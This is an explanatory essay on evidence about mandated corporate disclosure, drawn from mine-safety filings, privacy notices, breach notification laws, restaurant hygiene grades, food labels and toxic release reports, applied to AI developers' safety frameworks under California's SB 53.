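An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. The mine had received more than 600 citations for safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. Congress was working on the Dodd-Frank Act, a large reform of financial regulation, and a West Virginia senator added a section on mines. The section required companies registered with the SEC to report serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths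 at their mines in their quarterly and annual reports. They also had to file a notice on Form 8-K within four business days of an imminent danger order, which forces miners to leave part of a mine.

The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator, had published this information on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. The new rule therefore made almost no new facts public, and the information appeared in filings later than it did on the website. But the website was hard to use for anyone interested in a whole company. For example, it listed the Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming under the Bridger Coal Company. PacifiCorp, an energy company owned by the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway, owned two-thirds of Bridger Coal. After the rule, Berkshire Hathaway's annual report had a table with a row for each of its mines.

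Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) used this rule for a difference-in-differences study, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*. They compared mines owned by the 151 companies subject to the rule with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC, controlling for lasting differences between individual mines and for changes that affected all mines in a given year. The figures below are from the 2016 working paper, which they published in revised form in 2017.

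| Outcome | Mines under the rule | Other mines | Estimated effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety citations per hour of inspection, 2002–2013 | 2,726 | 23,533 | Down 11 percent |
| Injuries per hour worked, 2002–2013 | 2,168 | 8,321 | Down 13 percent |
| Coal produced per hour worked, from 2006 | Coal mines only | Coal mines only | Down 7.1 percent |

In other versions of the analysis, the fall was 11 to 13 percent for citations and 12 to 16 percent for injuries. The injury figures include only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept a miner away from work for at least a week, because mines are less likely to hide these than minor ones. Mines under the rule had an average of 1.45 such injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, so a fall of 13 percent means roughly one fewer such injury a year for every 500 workers.

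Safety improved, but productivity fell by 7.1 percent. With wages of $25 an hour, coal at $50 a ton and output of four tons an hour, labour costs equal 12.5 percent of revenue, so the fall adds about 0.9 percent of revenue to costs. The working paper's abstract and Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* both mistakenly give 0.9 percent as the fall in productivity. Christensen and colleagues do not claim that the rule was worth its cost, because they had no objective way to weigh injuries against output.

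#### Could something else explain the improvement?

Minor citations fell along with serious ones, which suggests that inspectors had not become more lenient once they knew that a serious citation would appear in a financial report. Lenient inspectors would probably have downgraded serious violations to minor ones, which companies did not have to report, so minor citations would have risen. Leniency also doesn't easily explain the fall in injuries.

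The disaster itself is a more serious rival explanation. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) found that in the second year after a mine disaster, accident rates fall by 18 to 80 percent at other mines in the same state, and productivity falls by 11 percent. Christensen and colleagues attribute the same pattern of fewer accidents and lower productivity to disclosure. If the disaster frightened SEC-registered owners more than private ones, or if more of the SEC-registered owners' mines were near it, the study's estimate of the rule's effect would include some of the disaster's effect.

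Christensen and colleagues tested this explanation against an earlier case. Two accidents in West Virginia killed 14 miners in January 2006, and newspaper coverage and Google searches about mine safety rose sharply, as they did again after the 2010 explosion. Congress responded to the 2006 accidents with a law that applied to every mine, regardless of owner. Mines that would later come under the disclosure rule did not improve more than the others. This makes the 2010 explosion a less likely explanation for the later results, although this is only one comparison and the 2010 explosion killed about twice as many people.

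The other checks also support the disclosure rule as the explanation. The two groups had followed similar trends in the years before it. The timing of the change did not match the 2008 financial crisis, and companies under the rule were not selling their most dangerous mines to private owners more often than before. Comparing only mines of similar size and type made little difference to the estimates. The study is probably the best evidence that repeating public information in a more prominent place can change conduct.

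#### Who or what made the managers act?

Investors reacted to the filings, but only modestly. Over the two trading days beginning with an 8-K about a danger order, the company's shares fell an average of 0.41 percent against the market, which is barely statistically significant by a lenient standard. Comparing reactions before and after the rule is more informative. Before the rule, when danger orders appeared only on the regulator's website, Christensen and colleagues found no measurable price reaction over five trading days. After it, shares fell by an average of 0.70 percent. Mutual funds also sold more of their holdings when an order appeared in a filing as well as on the website.

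However, 114 of the 151 companies never had to file one of these notices, so few managers experienced such a fall. Others may have acted to avoid one. They may also have acted because top executives had to certify the quarterly reports containing the safety record, which made it harder to claim they had not known about a problem. Christensen and colleagues could not measure how much certification mattered compared with investors' reactions. The difference matters for AI because a developer without listed shares would not experience the price reaction, but a legislature could still make its executives certify its disclosures.

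Glaeser and Guay (2017), in *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, accept that the mine study provides evidence of real effects, but discuss how much it shows about where and when other mandated filings would spread information. The mine rule helped by gathering records that were scattered and hard to trace to an owner. A developer already has its framework on its own website, so publishing it again elsewhere might help much less.

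Olsen et al. (2020), in *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, are more sceptical. They studied the same mine disclosures as an example of environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting and concluded that such mandates are unlikely to achieve their goals unless governments first research how serious an event should be before a company must report it. The mine rule required companies to report every serious citation, even those too small to matter to investors.

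The type of information also matters. Law firm Crowell & Moring reported that, nearly four years after the rule began, companies understood their duties well and the SEC had found little to criticise in their mine-safety disclosures. This is unsurprising because a company can hardly be vague about how many citations it received. A government inspector decided what counted as a violation, and anyone could check the company's total against the regulator's records.

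### How a filing differs from a safety framework

An independent auditor checks the financial statements in a listed company's annual report but does not audit the risk factors. A safety framework is closer to the risk factors because it is the company's own account of dangers and plans. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an outside audit, and the auditor will mainly check whether the developer kept its promises, not whether the promises were good.

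Securities law imposes stricter liability than SB 53 in some ways and looser liability in others. Investors who sue over a false filing can use the fall in the share price to calculate their losses. Private parties cannot sue for the penalty under SB 53, and a broken safety promise may cause no measurable loss unless a catastrophe follows. But a company that honestly describes a plan in its annual report can usually abandon it later without breaking securities law, while a large AI developer must follow its framework for as long as it is in force. SB 53 also has no safe harbour for cautionary wording, so a warning that "results may differ" would not by itself protect a developer that knew its statement was wrong.

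Feedback from share prices is weakest where the public most needs it. A developer without publicly traded shares has no daily share price, and Christensen and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to private firms. If a listed company owns the developer, the parent's share price reflects expected profits from the whole business. A weaker safeguard could raise that price if it allowed an earlier release and most of the risk fell on people other than shareholders.

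Another difference is that the mine rule made companies publish violations that inspectors had already found, whereas a framework describes what a developer intends to do. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a regular public count of each developer's safety failures, independently confirmed and signed by the developer's chief executive. California's incident reports don't provide this because they stay confidential.

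## What happened when companies had to publish privacy notices?

In a privacy notice, also called a privacy policy, a company describes in its own words how it will handle people's data. Outsiders can rarely check whether the company does what it says. Privacy notices are therefore a closer match for safety frameworks than the mine-safety filings, which repeated what government inspectors had found.

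The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, at first left privacy notices voluntary, hoping that customers would read them and favour the sites that protected them best. In 1998, 92 percent of US commercial websites collected data, but only 14 percent gave visitors notice of what they did with it (McDonald and Cranor 2008, *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*). California required commercial websites to post a notice from 2004, and sites across the country soon did the same. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, prescribes much of what a notice must contain and also limits what companies may do with the data.

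### Customers did not read them

McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take an American to read the notice on every website they visited in a year.

1. The median notice on 75 popular websites had 2,514 words. At 250 words a minute, it takes about 10 minutes to read.
2. The average user visited about 59 sites a month at work and 112 at home. Multiplying by 12 would count many sites repeatedly, so McDonald and Cranor reduced the work total by 34 percent and the home total by 26 percent. That left 1,462 different sites a year.
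3. Reading 1,462 notices at 10 minutes each takes 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

The 2008 estimates of the time a person would need to read the privacy notices of the sites they visit ranged from 181 to 304 hours a year. Valuing an hour at work at twice the average wage and an hour at home at a quarter of it put the national cost at $781 billion a year. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) found that the average notice took 17 minutes to read by 2021, which brought the yearly total to more than 400 hours. The 400-hour total still uses the 2008 estimate of how many sites people visit.

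Nobody could read every notice, but customers could read the few that matter most to them. In theory, a few careful readers could protect everyone else. Suppose a software company earns $20 from each of 1,000 buyers, and a harsher licence term would bring in another $1 from each. If two buyers read the term and leave, the company gains $958. If 48 leave, it loses money and has a reason to drop the term for everyone.

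*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tested this "informed minority" theory by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. So few readers would not lead a company to change a term unless its margins were very thin or the term was very unpopular.

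For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy notice by choosing a quick sign-up option, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a notice that would take about half an hour to read. The terms of service allowed the network to pass users' data to the US National Security Agency and to employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight percent of the students missed these clauses. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, by Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz, recounts that the software company PC Pitstop had earlier hidden an offer of money in its licence, and that four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000.

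### Did simpler notices help?

Many reformers have proposed shorter, clearer privacy notices because long documents in legal language put people off. Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested this idea in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). They randomly gave people different versions of a privacy notice before asking them about their sexual behaviour. The simplified versions followed recommended practice but had little or no effect on how well people understood the notice or how much they were willing to reveal.

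*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) found that displaying a software licence more prominently barely increased readership. Shoppers who did read it were about as likely to buy whether the terms were fair or one-sided. Wagner cites more encouraging earlier research, in which people understood a notice much better when they saw it as a table. But it is easier to help people understand a notice they have agreed to study than to get customers to look at one.

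Another idea was to have software read the notices. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, a technical standard from the early 2000s, let a website publish its notice in a form that a browser could compare with the user's preferences. No law required it, and few companies used it. Wagner found that about 5 percent of notices mentioned the standard in 2004, mostly to say that the ordinary text took priority over the machine-readable version. Many machine-readable versions also contained errors, and nobody could check whether they matched the ordinary text or what the site did.

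### What the GDPR did to the text

The GDPR requires companies to explain, among other things, why they collect data, who receives it and how long they keep it. They must do so in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Companies added the information but did not make it concise.

Amos, Acar and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, built an archive of more than a million privacy notices. The median length rose from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019, and rose faster after the GDPR. The median notice had also become harder to read, going from a US school grade of 11.9 in 2000 to 13.2, which is college level. Wagner found that notices mentioning the GDPR grew by 928 words on average between March and June 2018, compared with 159 words for the rest. This comparison probably exaggerates the law's effect, because companies that rewrote their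 notices for the GDPR were the most likely to name it.

*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) offers a better comparison. It examined websites popular in EU countries alongside a worldwide sample. The EU notices became 35 percent longer and the worldwide ones 25 percent longer. Coverage improved, especially of how long companies keep data. But while 25.2 percent of the EU notices became more specific about the company's practices, 22.7 percent became less specific. Some companies covered more topics by saying less about each. That is probably a rational response to enforcement, since a regulator can easily spot a missing topic but will struggle to prove that a paragraph is too vague.

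Even a long privacy notice may leave out some of what a site does. Amos and colleagues compared notices with earlier measurements of web tracking and found that companies mentioned common tracking technologies and outside firms far less often than they used them.

### How an unread notice can still bind a company

US law bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC treats a broken promise in a privacy notice as deception. The FTC must show that the statement was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would matter to them, but not that anyone read the notice or that the company meant to mislead. A company is therefore liable for what it wrote in a notice even if it had no duty to publish one. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog point out in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that nearly all of these cases end in a settlement. Courts have therefore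 ruled on few of them, and companies' lawyers study the settlements much as they would court decisions.

The FTC's case against Facebook shows how a regulator can hold a company to what it tells users about privacy. Facebook had told users that they could limit some information to their friends, and that outside apps would receive only the data they needed to operate. In 2011 the FTC alleged that apps used by a person's friends could get the restricted information anyway, and that apps could reach nearly all of a user's data. Facebook settled without paying a fine. The final order, issued in 2012, barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to pay for outside assessments every two years for twenty years. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

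Facebook's own statements gave the FTC a case it might not otherwise have had, but they did not make the company do what it said. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first act of deception, so the large penalty came only after a second round of alleged violations, eight years after the first complaint.

The FTC can also act when a company has made no promise of its own. CartManager, which supplied shopping-cart software to online shops, secretly rented out the shops' customer lists. CartManager had no privacy notice, but the shops had promised not to sell the data. McDonald and Cranor write that the FTC treated the rental as an unfair practice because it broke the shops' promises.

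### Did companies respond by promising less?

Deception law gives companies the same reason to be vague that SB 53 gives AI developers. If a company writes "we never share your data", the FTC has a case as soon as one department shares some, whereas "we may share data with partners for business purposes" is consistent with almost anything the company does. The vague version loses few sales, because hardly any customers read either one.

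A privacy notice may even protect the company from its customers. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, studied how people react when they learn that a seller lied to them and that the contract contradicts the lie. People who had not read the contract still tended to think it bound them.

Privacy notices have become vaguer, as this incentive would lead us to expect. In Amos and colleagues' archive, the share of notices containing the phrase "may include" rose by 24 percentage points between its lowest and highest levels, and the share containing "may collect" rose by 22. Wagner counted vague words, such as "mainly" and "significant", and found at least one in 72 percent of sentences in 2021. That share had been rising steadily for years and did not jump when the GDPR arrived.

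In *Decoding the Legalese*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 10,000 privacy notices. In 56.5 percent of cases where a company described a practice that applied to only some of the data it held, the model could not identify exactly which data the company meant. More complete notices scored no higher for transparency, and if anything slightly lower. However, the paper's transparency scale gives a low score to any statement that covers all of a user's data, so "we never sell any of your data" would score low even though it is clear.

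Individual edits reveal more than averages. Tang and colleagues found that TikTok's 2024 notice allowed other companies in its group remote access to user data only "as needed", and that TikTok dropped this limit in 2026. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared 74 versions of AI developers' privacy notices and found similar changes. The French developer Mistral first claimed to use "best practices" to filter personal data out of its training material, then changed this to "good practices". OpenAI removed the "may" from "we may aggregate" in its European notice, which made the statement firmer, and later put it back. Both companies also replaced the names of particular privacy laws with broader phrases that could cover several laws.

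Not every edit weakened a promise. OpenAI, for example, added the word "only" to a sentence about when it stores personal information. The share of vague sentences in AI developers' notices also fell, from 81 percent in 2023 to 75 percent in 2025. Companies can still make specific promises if they want to. Tang and colleagues compared two communications companies that use data commercially in almost the same way. One stated that it encrypts job applications and keeps certain data for three or five years, while the other offered "commercially reasonable safeguards" and did not say how long it keeps data.

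These studies are consistent with fear of enforcement making privacy notices vague, but they can't show that it did, because none compares companies that face deception claims with similar companies that don't. A company might also write "may" because its products change quickly, it operates under many different laws, or it copied the sentence from a rival. Tao and colleagues found a clause about user feedback in xAI's and Alibaba's notices that closely resembles an earlier one from Anthropic.

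Regulators sometimes got more from AI developers by acting directly against one company. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. Within a month, OpenAI added an explanation of its legal grounds for using personal data and a notice on model training, and it later gave users more control over whether it trained on their data. Tao and colleagues call this a correlation, but the timing and content of the changes make the ban a likely cause. The pressure came from losing access to a market, which is a much stronger threat than criticism from people who read a privacy notice.

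### Breach notification: disclosure after something goes wrong

Breach notification laws require a company to tell people when someone has obtained their personal data without permission, but they don't require it to describe its security in general. California's law, the first in the United States, took effect in 2003, and every state had such a law by 2018.

States adopted these laws at different times, so *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. The effect is modest, but none of the studies of privacy notices found any reduction in harm. The estimate relies on complaints to the FTC, and many victims never complain or don't know how the thief got their data.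 It also can't show whether companies improved their security or whether people who received a letter protected themselves, for instance by watching their bank accounts.

Some evidence suggests that companies responded. In 2007 the Samuelson Law, Technology and Public Policy Clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed a small group of corporate security chiefs, who said the laws had made senior managers take security more seriously. They also said the laws had encouraged encryption, partly because a company often doesn't have to report the loss of encrypted data. But encryption may do more to help companies avoid notices than to prevent losses. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), found no fall in publicised data losses at hospitals that used encryption, and losses through internal fraud and missing equipment were higher.

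Unlike a privacy notice, a breach notice arrives when the reader has a reason to pay attention and can still do something, and the company can't easily be vague about whether a breach happened. SB 53's incident reports also follow a specific event, but they are confidential, so the developer avoids much of the embarrassment that seems to have motivated companies that had to send breach notices.

### Why a list of required topics may not be enough

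SB 53 holds developers to the safety frameworks they write, much as the FTC holds companies to their own privacy notices. Developers may have an even stronger incentive to write flexible commitments, because the attorney general can seek a penalty for a first violation.

| | US privacy notice | GDPR privacy notice | SB 53 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required topics | Few under federal law, outside fields such as health and finance | Purposes, recipients, storage period, users' rights and others | Ten, including capability thresholds and security |
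| Limits on conduct apart from the company's own promises | Few under federal law | Many | Few |
| Likely result of a first violation | FTC order, usually without a fine | Fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

Unlike the FTC's approach, SB 53 prescribes the topics a developer must cover, so a developer can't avoid a difficult subject by leaving it out. Experience with the GDPR suggests that this will produce fuller documents, but not necessarily more specific ones.

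California has already tried requiring companies to address a topic without requiring any particular answer. Browsers used to offer a "Do Not Track" setting that asked websites not to follow the user around the web. Since 2014, state law has required sites to disclose how they respond to that request, but has allowed them to ignore it. Wagner found that by 2021, almost 32 percent of privacy notices mentioned Do Not Track, and nearly all of those said the site did not honour it.

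An AI developer could do the same under SB 53 by stating, for example, that it does not use outside assessors. Such a plain statement would be more useful than a vague paragraph, because journalists and legislators could easily compare it with what other developers do. But the Do Not Track disclosures were just as plain, and they put little pressure on websites because customers did not read them.

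## Why did some food labels and hygiene grades change products?

Supporters of mandated disclosure often cite restaurant hygiene grades and food labels as successes. A letter grade in a restaurant window is hard to miss, whereas few people open a privacy notice. The most famous finding about restaurant grades, that they reduced illness, has not held up well. There is better evidence that food companies changed their recipes, although it varies by ingredient.

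### What the Los Angeles grades did

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the result of their latest hygiene inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but the county had not required restaurants to show customers the results. Under the new rule, a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A card, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card showing its score.

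Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Average scores rose from about 75 to 90, but the county also changed its scoring rules twice in that period. After adjusting for those changes, the paper estimated that the cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, in cities that made display compulsory, and by 3.25 points in cities that left it optional. Inspectors gave every restaurant a card at its next inspection, so these estimates rely mainly on comparing scores before and after the cards. Some of the improvement could therefore be a reaction to the television report.

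The evidence on customers is stronger. Inspectors visited at random times, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that already had cards to those that didn't yet. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display their cards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at those with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7 percent at those with a B and fell by 1 percent at those with a C.

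Inspectors changed their behaviour too. After the cards arrived, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a small violation to keep them from getting a B. But restaurants also had about 19 percent fewer structural faults, such as poor ventilation or broken lavatories. An inspector can't easily ignore these, because a colleague would see the same fault on the next visit. So restaurants probably did make some real improvements.

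Jin and Leslie's best-known result is their estimate that compulsory hygiene grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles County by 20 percent. In 1998, these admissions fell by 13.3 percent in the county and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. The estimate also used other digestive illnesses as a comparison.

### The salmonella outbreak

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after that study. In 61 percent of the adoption debates they identified, officials or commentators cited the finding on illness.

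Ho and his co-authors had accepted the finding when they began planning a randomised trial of grades in and around Seattle. They then discovered that hospital admissions fluctuate so much that they would struggle to detect even a 20 percent fall in their trial. To learn why Los Angeles had been different, they collected hospital records for 1983 to 2009 and official reports of infections.

One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state, with hospital admissions peaking in 1994. The main cause appeared to be contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Infections then fell across the region, probably in large part because egg producers adopted stricter safety practices. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, after the peak, and they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which had largely escaped the outbreak.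 Neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, is a better comparison.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced grades | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's statistical model to the rest of Southern California as if its counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but they still found a fall in illness about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

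The model itself depended on the false assumption that food-borne illness and other digestive illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. When Ho and colleagues dropped this assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated effect of the grades disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply of the same title, accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall in the rest of Southern California. They maintained that it was pronounced compared with central and northern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, gave good reasons to doubt that the rule had this wider effect. Admissions had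 been falling since 1994. Inspectors also visited each restaurant only once or twice a year, so the cards would have taken months to appear even in Los Angeles. Yet the model showed an equally large effect throughout the region in the first quarter of 1998.

The outbreak is the more likely explanation, but grades may still affect illness. In a working-paper version of their study, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their improved methods could miss even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on revenue and hygiene scores, so Los Angeles still provides good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade and some evidence that restaurants become cleaner. It provides no reliable evidence that fewer people fall ill.

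### When the grade is unreliable

A grade is useful only if it reflects how clean the restaurant is. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined inspections in ten jurisdictions, concentrating on San Diego and New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so diners learned very little from the grade. In New York, inspectors were so inconsistent that a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later. Food-borne illness did not discernibly fall after New York began issuing letter grades in 2010. The city also moved inspectors away from more serious hazards to resolve disputes over grades.

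Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite San Diego as an example of firms distorting a simple signal. Jin replied in The Regulatory Review that firms manipulate only signals that matter to them, and that regulators should improve the measurement instead of abandoning it. She added that a cluster of high scores may partly reflect real improvement.

Her reply is reasonable for San Diego, where the county could make an A harder to earn. It doesn't help with New York, where the main problem was that two inspectors could reach different results in the same kitchen. A restaurant has less reason to spend money on hygiene if its grade depends heavily on who inspects it.

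### How food companies responded to labels

A food label can improve people's diets in two ways. Shoppers may choose different products, or producers may change their recipes, which also benefits shoppers who never read the label. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices*, by Shangguan and co-authors (2019), pooled 60 studies and estimated the two effects separately.

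| Who responded | What changed | Average change | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Calories consumed | Down 6.6 percent | 4.4 to 8.8 percent |
| Consumers | Total fat consumed | Down 10.6 percent | 3.5 to 17.7 percent |
| Producers | Artificial trans fat in products | Down 64.3 percent | 37.5 to 91.1 percent |
| Producers | Sodium in products | Down 8.9 percent | 0.6 to 17.3 percent |

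The trans-fat figure is by far the largest, but it comes from only three estimates. The sodium figure comes from four and is compatible with almost no change. Shangguan and co-authors found no significant change in the calories, saturated fat or fibre that producers put in their food.

Trans fat was unusually easy to remove because most of it came from partially hydrogenated oils, which manufacturers could often replace with other oils without customers noticing. The United States has required nutrition labels to list trans fat since 2006. Around the same time, researchers were publicising its link with heart disease and New York City was restricting it in restaurants, so labelling probably didn't cause the whole decline in trans fat.

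A producer may change its recipe even when few shoppers read the label, because it usually sells the same product to everyone. Suppose a company sells 100,000 packets of biscuits a year at a profit of 50 cents each, and a healthier oil would cost one cent more per packet. Switching would cost the company $1,000 a year. Keeping the old oil would cost it the same amount if 2 percent of its customers read the label and stopped buying. If more than 2 percent would leave, switching is cheaper, and customers who never read the label also get the healthier biscuits.

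This is the "informed minority" theory, which failed for software licences because almost nobody opened them. A nutrition label takes seconds to read, so it is more plausible that enough shoppers read it to influence the company. The company may also change its product before it loses any customers, perhaps because a rival has started advertising "0 grams trans fat".

### Chile's warning labels

In June 2016, Chile began requiring a black octagonal warning on the front of packaged food high in calories, sugar, sodium or saturated fat. The first sugar limit for solid food was 22.5 grams per 100 grams, and the government later lowered it in stages to 10 grams.

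In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Nano Barahona, Cristóbal Otero and Sebastián Otero (2023) studied how warning labels affected breakfast cereals. Shoppers switched from cereals with a warning to cereals without one, mostly away from products they had wrongly believed to be healthy. Most people would learn little from a warning on a chocolate cereal. Producers reformulated many products, and a noticeable cluster ended up just below the limits. Using an economic model, Barahona and his co-authors estimated that the labels benefited consumers by the equivalent of 1.8 percent of their spending, and that reformulation increased the benefit.

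The cluster is to be expected when a warning is either present or absent. Under the 22.5-gram limit, the maker of a cereal with 24 grams of sugar could avoid the warning by removing less than 2 grams. The maker of a cereal with 40 grams would have to remove almost half and would gain nothing from stopping at 30. A cereal with 15 grams could become sweeter without getting a warning.

Clustering just below a limit, which economists call bunching, is fairly harmless if the improvement is real and the danger rises gradually. A cereal with 22 grams of sugar is slightly better for people than the same cereal with 24. Bunching is a problem if the producer replaces the sugar with something just as harmful, or if only the measurement changes. A Los Angeles inspector who raised a score from 89 to 90 did not make the kitchen cleaner. Similarly, US rules let a producer declare zero trans fat if a serving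 contains less than half a gram, so someone who eats four servings with 0.4 grams each consumes 1.6 grams from a product labelled as having none. When an AI developer reports that a model falls just short of a capability threshold, there is the same question of whether the improvement is real, particularly if the developer chose the threshold and measured the model itself.

### What the successful labels had in common

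The Los Angeles cards and the food labels reduced a complicated product to a quantity people could compare, and put it where customers were already making a choice. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of restaurant hygiene scores in San Francisco, shows that the way scores are displayed can affect both customers and restaurants. When the review site Yelp began showing the scores, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by another 9 percent, and restaurants that had received an alert became less likely to get a second one.

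Hygiene grades can have less effect when restaurants choose whether to display them. Maricopa County introduced voluntary grade cards in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 58 percent of inspections after that led to a grade online. Violations fell only slightly, as Jin noted in her essay for The Regulatory Review. Optional display seems to have worked better in Los Angeles, but restaurants there may have expected it to become compulsory.

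| Feature | Hygiene grades | Food labels | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Inspection score | Amount of a nutrient | None; developers describe their approach to ten topics |
| Common scale | Same letters for every restaurant in the county | Same units and legal limits for every producer | Each developer defines its own thresholds |
| Display | Restaurant window | Package | Developer's website |
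| Outside check | Government inspectors | Laboratories can test a product bought in a shop | No audit required in California or New York; Illinois will require a yearly audit of compliance |
| Cheap way to improve | Often, for example by storing food at the right temperature | Often, for example by using another oil | For some safeguards, but delaying a release may be expensive |

Where a safety framework is displayed matters least, because an official or researcher who needs it will look for it. The lack of a common measure is a more serious problem. Two developers may both promise "rigorous" tests of whether their models can help with biological weapons, but a reader can't tell from that word which tests are harder to pass. A common format would make the documents easier to compare, but it would make the risks easier to compare only if developers also measured them in the same way.

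A single grade for AI safety would create other problems. Leslie warned in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that the restaurant results don't apply everywhere. People choosing a health insurer, for example, want different things, and an insurer might pursue the best grade even if it were based on the wrong criteria. Similarly, if one grade combined cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, a developer could raise it by improving whichever score was easiest to improve.

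Even a good measure may have less effect when improvement is expensive. A biscuit company can remove trans fat for perhaps a cent a packet, whereas an AI developer that holds back a model until its safeguards are ready may lose months of sales to a rival. The food evidence is therefore a better reason to expect cheap improvements, such as an extra test before release, than delayed releases.

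## When has environmental and social reporting changed corporate conduct?

Environmental and social reports often concern people who buy nothing from the company. Someone who lives downwind of a factory can't clean the air by choosing another product, just as nobody can avoid a dangerous AI model by cancelling a subscription. This makes these reports more like safety frameworks than food labels are. Good evidence shows that some environmental and social reports changed what companies did, but most of it comes from laws that required companies to report a measured quantity or a physical fact. When companies could describe their own policies and efforts instead, many met the legal duty without doing much else.

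### Toxic releases and drinking water

A 1986 US law requires factories to report every year how many pounds of certain chemicals they release. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes each plant's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) examined the first publication, in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with larger releases, and publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the data came out. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

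There is only weak evidence that the Toxics Release Inventory caused the fall in reported releases, though supporters of disclosure often credit it. Nobody had collected comparable figures before the law. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) point out in *Internalizing Externalities* that researchers could therefore study only the reaction to the first figures or the trend afterwards, so they can't tell whether releases were already falling. Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer (2003) looked for signs of public pressure in Massachusetts and found that house prices barely responded to the figures, even where reported releases later dropped.

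The reports may also be wrong, because the law lets plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared plants' reports with EPA air monitor readings and found that large reported cuts did not always appear in the readings. They also looked at the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of real measurements, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that some plants were guessing.

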